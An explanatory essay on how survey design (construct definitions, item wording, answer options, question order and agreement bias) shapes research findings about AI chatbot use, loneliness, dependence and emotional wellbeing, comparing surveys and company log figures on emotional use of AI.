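# How survey questions shape findings about AI's effects on wellbeing

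## What does a survey about AI and wellbeing measure?

Researchers who study AI chatbots and wellbeing want to know whether talking to systems such as ChatGPT, or to companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, makes people happier, lonelier or more distressed. Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires about how people use chatbots and how they feel. Researchers turn the answers into numbers and look for a link between chatbot use and feelings. Measuring feelings is an old problem in psychology. Flake and Fried (2020) point out in *Measurement Schmeasurement* that anyone on a bus can see how tall the other passengers are but has little insight into their states of mind. Researchers have to choose questions to stand in for a state of mind, and different questions can produce different findings.

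In psychology, a construct is something a researcher wants to know about but cannot observe directly. The AI studies focus mainly on three constructs, which are loneliness, emotional use and dependence. Loneliness is the unpleasant feeling of having less company, or less close company, than one wants, so a person can live alone without feeling lonely or feel lonely in a marriage. Emotional use means using AI for support, comfort, personal advice or company. It includes companionship use, in which the chatbot serves as a friend or partner. Researchers agree least on the meaning of dependence, and have used the term for heavy practical reliance, emotional attachment and an addiction-like loss of control.

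### From a claim to a correlation

A researcher testing whether chatbots make people lonelier first has to define what she is measuring. Loneliness could mean a feeling that comes and goes within a day or a condition that has lasted for years. Another researcher might instead study isolation, meaning how few people someone sees. Chatbot use also needs a definition, because it includes both repairing a spreadsheet with ChatGPT and confiding in a Replika "partner" every night.

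She then needs an operationalisation, the concrete question, scale or log measure that stands in for a construct. For loneliness, she could use a single item (one question or statement). In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave the statement "I feel lonely" to users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. Or she could use a scale, a set of items that together give one score. The randomised trial in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) used the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale, which has statements such as "I am no longer close to anyone". A person could agree with that statement without calling themselves lonely.

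Researchers can measure chatbot use in different ways. A survey could ask only for hours per day. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) instead adapted a scale first written for Facebook. Two of its seven items cover how many chatbots a person talks to and for how long each day. The other five cover the person's emotional connection to the chatbots and the chatbots' place in their daily routine. The average of all seven is an "intensity" score. If lonelier people have higher scores, the time, the attachment or both could explain it, and a survey that asked only about hours might find no link with loneliness.

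A researcher also has to decide how to word the questions, which answers to offer and what period to ask about. The trial offered four answers, from "I never feel this way" to "I often feel this way". Another team might ask how people felt yesterday. In its *Guidelines on Measuring Subjective Well-being*, the OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises national statistics offices, considers questions about feelings most accurate when they cover a short period, such as 24 hours.

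Researchers then have to turn the answers into a scale score. Flake and Fried point out that a ten-item questionnaire can be added up in 1,023 ways, since each item can be counted or left out and at least one must be counted. A 20-item scale can be added up in more than a million ways. Nobody tries more than a few of these, but a few may be enough to turn a weak result into a publishable one, and readers cannot tell whether this happened unless the researchers list the items they counted.

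Finally, she calculates a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two scores rise and fall together. To do this, she has to decide whom to include and what to hold constant. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 people and reached 439 of them again about a year later, by which time 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots. The team entered the chatbot engagement of those 108 as zero. They also repeated the analysis without them and got consistent results, but another team could have dropped the 108 at the outset and never checked whether that affected the results. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, relationship status and length of chatbot use; another team might have added income or a history of depression.

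A correlation also falls short of the word "make" in the original claim. Lonely people may turn to chatbots, or a move to a new city may bring on both the loneliness and the chatting. Researchers have three main designs for dealing with this:

- A cross-sectional study measures everyone once, and so cannot show which came first.
- A longitudinal study measures the same people at two or more times, and can show whether heavier use comes before a change in how they feel.
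- A randomised trial assigns people by chance to use a chatbot or to do something else (in the Replika trial, word games), so that only luck separates the groups at the start.

Better study designs help establish cause and effect, but they don't correct a poor choice of how to measure a concept. Flake and Fried state that neither advanced statistics nor a large sample can correct it.

### The several meanings of wellbeing

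Many of the AI studies report on "wellbeing" rather than loneliness, a broader term that gives researchers more choice about what to measure. The OECD defines subjective wellbeing as good mental states and divides it into three components. Life evaluation is a person's considered judgement of their life, which statistics offices usually measure with a question about life satisfaction. Affect is a person's feelings and moods, typically at a particular time. Eudaimonia is the sense that one is living well and that the things one does are worthwhile. Clinical researchers often mean symptoms instead, such as those of depression or anxiety. Other researchers mean social connection, which the OECD places outside subjective wellbeing, alongside income and health in a broader framework.

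Loneliness is hard to place in this scheme because it is a feeling, but one about a person's connections to other people. In an OECD working paper, *Measuring affective components of subjective well-being*, Kudrna, Nanomi Arachchige and colleagues (2024) group it with pain and joy among the feelings that national surveys should measure.

The distinctions matter because the components can change in different ways in the same person. Someone who talks to a companion app every evening might feel calmer each night, rate their life the same as before, and see friends less often. A researcher who measured mood would record a benefit, one who measured life satisfaction would record no effect, and one who measured social contact would record a harm.

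Zhang and colleagues averaged six items from a longer questionnaire, the Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving, into a single wellbeing score. There was one item each for life satisfaction ("I am satisfied with my life"), good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and social support. Higher scores mean greater wellbeing, so the answers to "I feel lonely" and "I feel bad most of the time" count in reverse. Six items take under a minute to answer, and an average is steadier than any single answer. But loneliness makes up only a sixth of the score, so a one-point change on that item moves the average by about 0.17. The items also changed by different amounts. Between the two surveys, the average answer shifted by 0.68 points on belonging and 0.25 on loneliness.

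The team found that people who kept up a high level of social engagement with chatbots tended to have slightly lower wellbeing at the second survey. A person one standard deviation higher in early engagement (the usual unit for the spread of scores) had later wellbeing two or three hundredths of a standard deviation lower through this sustained engagement. Early engagement had no detectable direct link with later wellbeing. A newspaper that reported this as "chatbots make people lonelier" would go beyond the evidence by claiming that chatbots caused the difference and by treating an average of six things as a measure of loneliness.

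### Reliability and validity

Every survey score contains some error, which can be random or systematic. Random error has no consistent direction. For example, one respondent may have slept badly, another may have misread the question, and a third may have clicked the wrong box. With enough respondents, these errors largely cancel out in an average, though they still weaken the measured link between two scores. Systematic error pushes answers in one direction. If people understate their loneliness because they find it embarrassing, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate that is still too low.

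A comparison between groups can still be valid if a systematic error affects everyone equally, but an error that differs between the groups can bias it. Suppose that people who confide in a chatbot every day have grown more comfortable admitting to loneliness. A researcher could then mistake their greater candour for greater loneliness.

Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is named after. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not random error. Researchers usually report reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people who score high on one item also score high on the others. In the first survey by Zhang and colleagues, the six wellbeing items had an alpha of 0.88, which is good. It means that roughly 12% of the variation was random error, counting only error that shows up as disagreement between items.

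Alpha doesn't show what the items have in common, though. *What are we really measuring?* (2026) argues that items can correlate because they share vocabulary rather than any underlying psychology. "I feel good most of the time" and "I feel bad most of the time" differ by a single word, and some of the correlation between them may come from their shared wording.

A score can therefore be reliable without being valid. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. One scale had a "functional dependence" subscale, but after reading its items, they concluded that it mostly reflects trust in what the AI produces. A student who trusts ChatGPT this week will probably trust it next week and score much the same, so the score could be highly reliable. It would still be a poor measure of dependence, since people can trust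 a tool, such as a good dictionary, without depending on it. Conversely, "I feel lonely" closely matches the construct of loneliness, but a single answer on a bad evening is a noisy measure of it.

Measures often lack evidence of validity. Flake and Fried cite a check of seven journals in educational behaviour, in which between 40% and 93% of the measures had no such evidence.

### When names mislead

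Psychologists have known for more than a century that a scale's name is a poor guide to what it measures. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two measures capture the same thing because they share a name. The blog post *Naming measurement instruments* (2025) compares it to buying almond milk by mistake for cow's milk. The jangle fallacy is the reverse, assuming that measures with different names capture different things. In *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, Wulff and Mata (2025) give the example of "I finish whatever I begin", a statement that can serve as a measure of grit or of conscientiousness. They also cite a count that found more than 38,000 constructs and 43,000 measures, most of them rarely used, in one large database of psychological tests.

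Researchers use the word "dependence" for different things when they study AI. Dagnino and colleagues sorted the studies in their review into three groups, covering addiction or compulsive use, handing over one's thinking to AI, and emotional attachment, and authors in all three groups used the word. One scale combined loss of control with emotional attachment in a single score, which also partly reflected a preference for ChatGPT that may only mean people find it useful. The scale's items included "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information". Two people could get the same total, one because they cannot stop using ChatGPT and the other because they prefer it for finding information. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that young adults' accounts of their own dependence did not match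 some existing measures, particularly those based on time.

The jangle fallacy also appears in the same review. Several teams used one adapted version of a social media addiction scale, but one team called what it measured "problematic use" and another called it "dependence", which that team defined as excessive reliance. A reader who relied on the names would count two separate findings when both may be the same finding. A related problem occurs when the items in two measures overlap. One study measured dependence partly with items about anxiety over AI, then tested whether dependence correlated with AI anxiety, so some correlation was bound to appear.

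According to *Beyond redundancy* (2026), psychologists have given more attention to jangle, where scales with different names measure the same thing, because standard statistical tools can detect the duplication. No such routine check exists for scales that share a name but measure different things. This second error looks more serious for AI dependence, and the practical remedy is to read the items in each scale.

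Flake and Fried suggest asking six questions about any study: what the construct is, why the researchers chose this measure, what exactly the measure was, how they turned answers into a score, whether they changed an existing scale, and whether they wrote a new one on the spot. Zhang and colleagues answer the question about changes. In their first survey, people had to pick one main purpose for using chatbots from four options, including companionship. In the second, people rated each purpose separately, because so many had several. The new question is probably better, but the team acknowledge that it limits direct comparison of companionship use between the two surveys.

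### Laws, products and advice

Studies like these already inform decisions. In its July 2025 analysis *SB 243*, California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) told legislators about a survey of 1,000 ChatGPT users. The few who used ChatGPT as a companion reported greater loneliness and less social interaction. The committee took this from an article in *Scientific American* and did not mention which questions the users had answered. In its coverage of the bill, StateScoop, a news site on state government technology, cited a study from the MIT Media Lab that linked heavier daily use with loneliness, dependence and "problematic" use, which all have the difficulties described above. The bill became law that year, but surveys were only part of the argument for it. The committee gave far more space to suicides and lawsuits.

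The findings also inform product design and advice to parents. Zhang and colleagues recommend that companies stop treating engagement as a main goal for AI companions and design them to encourage contact between people. *From social media to artificial intelligence* (2025), a review in a Lancet journal by researchers on young people's mental health, warns that work on AI could repeat the shortcomings that led to misunderstandings about the harms of social media. The warning extends to advice for caregivers and evidence for policymakers.

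In the version described in the committee's *SB 1119* (2026), a follow-up California bill would go further by limiting children to one hour in a single chatbot conversation and two hours a day, unless a parent changed the setting. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the governor signed a set of bills in September 2026 that include limits on chatbot sessions. Time limits make most sense if time spent with chatbots causes the harm, but studies that combine time, attachment and daily habit into one measure of chatbot use cannot show whether it does.

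## How much can a question's wording change the answer?

A person answering a question about hours spent with a chatbot has to decide what counts as a chatbot, remember using one, estimate a total and choose from the options on the page, even though the question looks simpler than one about dependence. In the 1980s the psychologist Roger Tourangeau described answering a survey question as four steps: understanding the question, recalling relevant information, forming a judgement and fitting that judgement to the available answers. *Assessing frequency reports of mundane behaviors* (Schwarz, 1988) used a similar list for questions about how often people do everyday things, and described errors at every step.

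### Understanding and remembering

In a British readership survey, William Belson asked people whether they had "looked at" any copy of various papers in the past three months, then asked them to explain the question. Schwarz recounts that some took "looked at" to mean seeing a paper on a bookstall, while others took it to mean reading most of it. Many overlooked "any copy" and answered about their own copy, and people tended to treat "three months" as a vague "recently". Belson concluded that people who find a question hard are likely to change it into an easier one.

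The term "AI" leaves at least as much room for interpretation. In *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the newsletter secondraven tried to explain why two polls from 2025 disagreed. Ipsos found Americans almost evenly split on whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, while Pew Research Center found far more Americans concerned about AI than excited. The newsletter's team repeated one of the polls with 500 US adults, interviewed them about their answers, and found that they had different things in mind when they read "AI". The two polls also asked about different things, and a person can see the benefits of AI products and still worry about AI, so differing interpretations of the term probably explain only part of the gap.

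A researcher can reduce the confusion by putting a definition next to the question. In *Polling the Public on AI Usage*, a questionnaire from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, people report how many messages they sent to chatbots over the last seven days. The instruction reads "Count each time you typed something and hit send." This defines a message, but someone who sent 200 will still have to guess the number. A definition also works only if people read it, and Belson's respondents missed two words in the middle of a sentence.

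Answers also depend on how a question prompts recall, because people seldom keep a separate memory of each ordinary event and so can't simply count. Schwarz and Seymour Sudman asked people how often they had eaten dinner in a restaurant. Those asked one general question about the past three months reported 20.5 visits on average, while those asked separately about Chinese, Greek, Italian, American, Mexican and fast-food restaurants reported 26.0. People asked about only the past month reported 13.7 visits, although the three-month answers work out at seven to nine a month. People were also more likely to say they had tried to remember actual visits when asked about one month (62%) than when asked the general three-month question (32%).

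The higher figures may be closer to the truth, since people tend to forget ordinary events. But they could also be too high, because people often place a vivid older event inside the period asked about, an error known as telescoping. A question about chatbot use in the past week would draw more on memory than one about the past year, but it would miss many of the people who confide in a chatbot once a month.

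People have even less information to draw on when asked how they have changed. According to Schwarz, they tend to start from how they feel now and work backwards, using their own theory of what should have happened. In one study, people who had taken a skills course that did not improve their skills remembered being worse beforehand. Patients in a pain treatment programme remembered more pain than they had written down at the time. Users may reason the same way when asked "Has your chatbot made you feel less lonely?", and someone who believes in the product could sincerely report an improvement that never happened.

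### The options on the page

In the classic experiment on answer options, published as *Response scales* (1985), Schwarz, Hippler, Deutsch and colleagues asked 132 German adults how many hours of television they watched a day. Half the sample chose from six options that rose in half-hour steps from "up to ½ hour" to "more than 2½ hours". The other half had options running from "up to 2½ hours" to "more than 4½ hours". Both groups could therefore report watching more than two and a half hours, and 16.2% of the group with low options did so, compared with 37.5% of the group with high options.

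The difference could come from embarrassment, if people avoid an option that looks extreme, or from guesswork, if people who don't know their own hours assume that the middle of the range is normal and place themselves near it. To separate the two explanations, Schwarz and a colleague asked American students about other people's viewing as well as their own. Embarrassment should matter most when students describe themselves, and guesswork when they describe people they know little about. Switching from low to high options raised the share of answers above ten hours a week by 32 percentage points for the students' own viewing, 37 for a close friend's and 58 for a typical student's, which points to guesswork.

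Klein, Ratliff and colleagues replicated the television result in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), which tested it and 12 other effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. The difference between low and high options was about half a standard deviation, the same as in 1985. Two-thirds of the individual samples showed a clear effect, and none showed a clear effect in the opposite direction. Questions about chatbot time are probably just as vulnerable to this effect, because many people open ChatGPT for a few minutes at a time and don't keep a running total.

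Answer options can also change what people think a question is about. When Schwarz and others asked how often people felt "really irritated", some respondents had options from "several times daily" to "less than once a week", while others had options from "several times a year" to "less than once every three months". The first group later gave milder examples of irritation, presumably because serious irritations rarely happen several times a day. Similarly, the options for a question about how often people turn to a chatbot when upset could affect whether they take "upset" to mean passing annoyance or real distress.

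People are more likely to give an answer when it is on a list. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans what was most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. When "to think for themselves" was on a list, 61.5% chose it, but only 4.6% gave an answer of that kind when there was no list. Surveys that list "companionship" among the uses of AI should likewise find more of it than surveys that ask people to name their uses, which is one reason estimates of emotional use differ.

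The most troubling finding of the 1985 study for wellbeing research is that the response options also affected answers to later questions. People given the low options rated television as more important in their lives. In a second experiment, with 79 employees, those given the low options were less satisfied with the variety of their leisure time. Schwarz and colleagues concluded that people had read the options as a guide to what was average and judged themselves against it. A chatbot survey could create a link between use and wellbeing in the same way. If the top option is "more than 1 hour a day", heavy users would all tick it, might conclude that their use is unusual, and might then rate their lives a little lower. This extrapolates from television, but a researcher could avoid the risk by asking about wellbeing first or letting people type in a number.

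### Question order

Strack, Martin and Schwarz tested whether one question can change the answer to the next, and reported the results in *The context paradox in attitude surveys* (1987) and *Priming and communication* (1988). In one experiment, 180 students at the University of Illinois reported how happy they were with life in general and how often they went on dates. The correlation between the two answers was −0.12, indistinguishable from zero, when the happiness question came first, and 0.66 when the dating question came first. In a parallel experiment that asked about happiness with dating, the same change in order raised the correlation from 0.16 to 0.55.

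Strack and colleagues argue that people asked about life in general use whatever comes to mind rather than reviewing all of it, and that a question about dating brings dating to mind. A third group of students in each experiment also saw the dating question first, but after an introduction saying that the survey would now ask about two areas of life. In this group, the correlations between the two answers fell back to 0.15 and 0.26. The researchers compare this to ordinary conversation. Someone asked "How is your wife?" and then "And how is your family?" will probably talk about the children, having already covered the wife. Similarly, students who saw the two questions as a pair seem to have left dating out of their answer about life in general.

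Average happiness hardly differed between the groups, so a researcher comparing only averages would have missed the effect. Research on AI and wellbeing relies heavily on correlations, and a team that asks about chatbot use just before life satisfaction could in principle strengthen the link it is trying to measure. Question order can also shift averages. Schuman and Presser found that 52.4% of married Americans called themselves "very happy" when the question about general happiness came first, but only 38.1% did when it followed a question about their marriage.

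Based on results like these, Schwarz and Strack (1999) argued in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being* that reports of wellbeing do not reflect a stable inner state at all, and that people form them on the spot from whatever information is available. If that were right, we would learn little about chatbots from a study of chatbots and life satisfaction, because the answers would depend largely on the questionnaire.

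Later evidence suggests much smaller effects. On Replication Index, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack objects that the large effects come from a few studies by Schwarz and Strack. He cites a 2005 meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results), which he wrote with Shigehiro Oishi, as evidence that other researchers have found much weaker effects, often too small to tell from chance. FORRT, a research-training network that tracks replications, lists one failed attempt to repeat a study similar to the dating study on its page *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences*. The original 1991 study asked 100 participants about their satisfaction with a relationship and with life as a whole. The correlation between the two answers was 0.67 when the relationship question came first and 0.32 when it came second. When Klein and colleagues repeated the study in 2018 with 7,460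 people, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.44, a small difference in the opposite direction. Other tasks in the same session might have affected the answers, but among the 470 people who answered these questions before any other task, the correlation was 0.41 in both orders.

The replication deserves more weight than the originals, which had about 60 students in a group. In groups that small, chance alone can shift a correlation by up to 0.25 in either direction. The replication's result may not apply to AI, though. Most people probably think of their relationship when they rate their life, whether or not a survey has just mentioned it. Few would think of ChatGPT, so a question about it might influence the next answer more. Researchers can avoid this with no extra work by putting the wellbeing questions first. Some AI researchers already take care over question order. *Can Humans Detect AI?*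 (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, put open questions before those with fixed options and saved "What do you think this study was about?" for last.

### Agreement, embarrassment and loaded words

Many AI surveys present statements and ask people how far they agree. Some people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which psychologists call agreement bias or acquiescence. The usual remedy is to word some statements in the opposite direction and reverse their scores. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reproduces a five-item scale of attitudes to AI with four favourable statements, such as "I believe that AI will improve my life", and only one reversed statement, which describes AI as a threat to humans. If the answers run from 1 to 5 and a person gives every statement a 4, the average after the reversal is 3.6. That counts as a mildly favourable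 attitude, though the person may have no view. Reversed statements can also be easy to answer wrongly when they contain a negative. For example, a person who knows how AI can help has to disagree with "I do not know how AI technology can help me", a statement from another scale in the same survey.

Agreement bias is most harmful when it affects both measures in a correlation. Suppose a survey measures dependence with "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" and loneliness with "I feel lonely", and people rate their agreement with both. Those who agree readily will score higher on each, so the two scores will rise together even if dependence and loneliness are unrelated. This is a form of shared-method bias, in which measuring two things the same way in the same person creates or inflates a correlation. Asking "How often do you feel lonely?" instead would remove this particular problem.

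People may misreport their habits because of social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make them look good, but sometimes the cause is something else. Using experiments within two representative surveys, the political scientist Markus Prior found that people overstate how much television news they watch because of poor memory and faulty inference, not a wish to look good. This result may not apply to AI companionship, because talking to a Replika partner every night is more embarrassing to admit than missing the news. Loneliness also carries a stigma, so some surveys avoid the word "lonely". To encourage honest answers, researchers can promise anonymity, place a sensitive question among harmless ones, or word it so that the behaviour sounds common, though Schwarz warns that such wording may introduce its own biases.

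Changing a single word can change the answers a great deal. In 1941 Donald Rugg reported that 62% of Americans answered "no" when asked whether the United States should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% answered "yes" when asked whether it should forbid them. "Forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow". Agreement bias, the tendency to say yes, can't explain the gap because it would have pushed the figures the other way. When Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014, the effect was about three times as large. A poll on whether the law should "allow" or "forbid" companion chatbots for children could have the same problem.

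Researchers can also write questions that presuppose a problem. "How worried are you about your reliance on AI?" gives respondents no way to say they don't rely on AI, and even those who answer "not at all worried" seem to concede that they do. Dependence surveys are especially prone to this because researchers usually design them to find a problem.

### One question asked four ways

The example below is invented. The expected effects are predictions based on the research above, and nobody has measured them for these wordings. The example starts with a plain question, which people answer by typing in a number: "On a typical day, how many minutes do you spend talking to AI chatbots about your feelings or personal problems?"

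| Change | New wording | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| High answer options | The same question, with options from "up to 1 hour" to "more than 4 hours" | More people report over an hour than if the options stopped there. The effect is largest among people who use chatbots in short bursts and have to guess. |
| A definition first | "Please include any request for advice about health, work or relationships, however brief." | Reported time rises, and some people who would have typed zero now count themselves as users. |
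| An agree-or-disagree statement | "I spend too much time talking to AI chatbots about my feelings." | People who agree readily score higher. A guilty ten-minute user may agree while a contented four-hour user disagrees, so the item no longer measures time. |
| A reassuring introduction | "Many people find it helpful to talk to AI chatbots about personal problems." | More people report some use. The researcher can't tell whether they are being more honest or following the hint. |

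The first two versions could still give a fair comparison between heavier and lighter users if the change in wording affects everyone's answers in the same way. The agree-or-disagree version is worse for this comparison because it measures guilt as well as time, and people who feel guilty about their habits may also report lower wellbeing for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

### Split ballots and cognitive interviews

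Researchers can test such predictions with a split ballot, as in the television experiment, where random halves of a sample get different wordings. Because assignment is random, any difference in answers larger than chance would produce must come from the wording. Large pollsters are already set up to do this. For example, the programming notes for Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 177* (2025), a survey about news, specify that each panel member is randomly assigned to Form 1 or Form 2.

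There doesn't seem to be a well-known split ballot on questions about chatbots and wellbeing. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) has a similar design. Participants read randomly assigned briefing packets that described AI in either human-like or plain terms, and gave their views before and after. But the study varied the wording of the packets, whereas a split ballot would vary the wording of the questions.

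Split ballots need a lot of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two percentages near 50%, a team needs about 400 people in each half. To have the same chance of detecting that a new wording raises a correlation from 0.1 to 0.2, it needs about 1,500 in each half, or 3,000 in all, which is more than twice as many as Zhang and colleagues surveyed. A split ballot also can't show which wording is right, though researchers often assume that the one with the higher figure is more accurate. They could check reported hours of chatbot use against log data, but they can't check reported loneliness that way.

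Cognitive interviews help show how people understand a question. The interviewer asks people to think aloud as they answer, or to restate the question in their own words, much as Belson did with his newspaper readers. A dozen interviews might be enough to reveal that some people count Google's AI summaries as a chatbot, or take "emotional support" to mean therapy and leave out a chat about a bad day at work. A sample that small can't establish how common a misreading is or how much it shifts a result, so a split ballot is useful too.

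Interviews also depend on people knowing how they reached an answer, and often they don't. A participant in the television experiment would probably have explained her answer by describing her evenings, without mentioning the response options.

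## What counts as emotional use of AI?

Estimates of how many people use AI for emotional reasons range from 4% of American adults to 72% of American teenagers. Age explains part of the gap, but the researchers also asked different questions. The 4% are adults who use chatbots for company, while the 72% are teenagers who have tried an AI companion, broadly defined, at least once.

### One survey, several answers

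The 72% comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), which reports a survey of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 for Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises American families on technology. The survey defined AI companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with", such as Character.AI and Replika. Using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could count too. The definition's examples of use included chatting about one's day. The survey asked, "How often do you interact with AI companions?", and the 72% includes everyone from teenagers who had tried one once to those who used one daily. About half (52%) used companions at least a few times a month, and 13% used them daily.

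Another question in the same survey produced much lower figures. When Robb and Mann asked "Which of the following describes how you use or view AI companions?", 33% of the teenagers chose at least one of five social uses. The most common was conversation practice (18%), followed by emotional or mental health support (12%), role-play (12%), friendship (9%) and romance (8%). More teenagers (46%) chose "as a tool or program" than chose at least one social use. But the question combines use and view, and a teenager can view a chatbot as a program and still use it for comfort.

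All these figures describe the same teenagers, so age and nationality can't explain the differences. Common Sense Media put the highest figure in the title of its press release, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*.

The number of answers a survey allows also affects its findings. Robb and Mann let teenagers who use AI companions choose up to three reasons for doing so, and fewer than one in ten chose feeling less lonely. A teenager who chose entertainment, curiosity and advice could not also choose loneliness.

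### Several figures of about a third

Some surveys seem to agree that about a third of people use AI emotionally. In a Gallup poll of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported in its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 that 33% of UK adults had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year. In an 11-country survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, more than a third of adolescents and young adults said they had an AI companion (Crossmap News, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*, 2026).

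Robb and Mann's 33% probably agrees with the British figure by coincidence. Their figure includes teenagers who only practised conversation, which few people would call companionship, while the British figure covers adults and includes emotional support. "Having" a companion suggests a continuing relationship, but someone can use AI as a companion for one evening. Gault's article uses both phrases for the same Gallup figure.

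Gallup also found that 68% had asked AI for advice, whereas only 18% of the companion users in Robb and Mann's survey chose advice as a reason for using companions. Gallup counted everyone who had ever asked any AI for advice, even if it was about a laptop. Robb and Mann asked why people used companions and let them choose up to three reasons. Only personal advice counts as emotional use, so Gallup's 68% can't serve as an estimate of it.

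Two 2026 surveys of American adults produced very different figures. *AI as a secret confidant* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports Pew Research Center's finding that 10% use chatbots for "emotional support or advice" and 4% for company. Among adults under 30, 20% use them for support or advice. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), a research centre at Elon University, classed 27% of internet-using adults as "AI companion users". Most American adults use the internet, so the different base explains little of the gap. The centre's definition is broader than Pew's category. It covers anyone who has used chatbots such as ChatGPT for "social, emotional and personal purposes", including people who have since stopped.

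The centre's report has the same title as a 2025 study mentioned earlier, *The Rise of AI Companions*. The purposes it lists for these users range from amusement to companionship when they feel lonely. The accompanying news release, Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), uses the word "significant" in describing the same 27%. Someone who once asked Claude about a quarrel with a friend could fit the definition without having had a significant relationship with Claude.

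### People, conversations and messages

AI companies can count emotional use in their own records, and their figures are far lower. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude were emotional, a category that included coaching and advice about relationships. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. How People Use ChatGPT, published that September by OpenAI researchers and co-authors, classified 1.9% of messages as about relationships and personal reflection.

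These shares are compatible with the surveys because they count conversations or messages instead of people. Suppose 100 people each have 30 chatbot conversations a month, and for 33 of them, one of those conversations is about feeling lonely. A survey would find that 33% of people had used a chatbot emotionally. The company's logs would show 33 emotional conversations out of 3,000, or 1.1%. The share of messages could differ from both, because a conversation about a divorce may take a hundred messages, while a request for a recipe may take two.

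Some reports give a percentage without making clear what it is a percentage of. Axios' *AI companions* (2025) cites a finding from Aura, which sells online safety software to families, that children used AI for companionship "42% of the time". The figure could be a share of conversations, messages or minutes, and a reader could also mistake it for a share of children.

In the table below, full questions and short phrases in quotation marks are original wording. The other entries describe the category.

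| Source | Who or what it counts | Question or category | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | US teenagers aged 13–17, 2025 | "How often do you interact with AI companions?" | 72% ever, 52% at least a few times a month |
| Robb and Mann | The same teenagers | "Which of the following describes how you use or view AI companions?" | 33% any social use, 12% emotional support, 9% friendship |
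| Gallup, in Gault | People aged 15–22 in 16 countries, 2026 | Has used AI as a companion; has asked it for advice | 33%; 68% |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK adults, 2025 | Has used AI for emotional purposes in the past year | 33% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adults who use the internet, 2026 | Has used chatbots for "social, emotional and personal purposes" | 27% |
| Pew, in O'Sullivan | US adults, 2026 | Uses chatbots for "emotional support or advice"; for company | 10%; 4% |
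| Anthropic | Conversations with Claude, 2025 | An AI model classes the conversation as emotional | 2.9% |
| OpenAI | Messages to ChatGPT, 2025 | An AI model classes the message as relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |

### Three measures in one study

A study of Character.AI users shows how much the measure matters even on a single app. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured companionship use in three ways. The study was cross-sectional and separate from the team's 12-month follow-up described earlier. The survey was completed by 1,131 American adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 237 also donated chat histories, containing 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages.

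Participants had to have used the app for over a month and talked to at least three different characters. The second requirement excluded people who talked to only one AI partner, and they might be the clearest case of companionship use.

The lowest figure came from a forced-choice question, "What is your primary use for character chatbots?" The options were productivity, entertainment, social or relational use, curiosity and "other". The social option, which 11.8% chose, had a description that began "Seeing chatbots as a personal, human-like means of interaction with social value". The team then relabelled it "companionship", a word respondents never saw. Someone who chats with an invented boyfriend every evening could easily have chosen the entertainment option, "for fun or to pass the time", instead.

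The team also asked, "Can you describe your relationship with character chatbots in a few keywords", and gave "friend, system, partner, tool" as examples. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sorted the answers, and 51.0% contained companionship terms. Two of the four examples were such terms, so some people may have repeated them. The word "relationship" in the question also nudges people towards describing one.

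These two measures overlap less than one might expect. Among people who had not chosen the social option, 46.8% used companionship terms. About 18% of those who had chosen it did not, as calculated from the published percentages. Of all participants, 41.4% described the relationship in ways that fitted several categories, which a question about one main purpose can't record.

One AI model summarised each session in the donated chats, and GPT-4o classified the summary. It classified at least one session as companionship for 92.9% of donors. This threshold is very easy to reach because the average donor shared about 20 sessions. If each session had only a 12% chance of being about companionship, about 92% of people with 20 sessions would have at least one. The donors were also self-selected and made up a fifth of the sample.

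The 11.8%, 51.0% and 92.9% therefore measure different things: whether companionship is a person's main purpose, whether the person uses the vocabulary of companionship, and whether a donor has ever had such a chat. Zhang and colleagues conclude that companionship is more common in practice than people's stated purposes suggest. They are probably right, but the difference between 12% and 93% doesn't measure how much people under-report it, because someone who has one romantic role-play among 20 adventure stories can truthfully say that their main purpose is entertainment. The team acknowledge that romance can be part of a story instead of an attempt to keep up a relationship.

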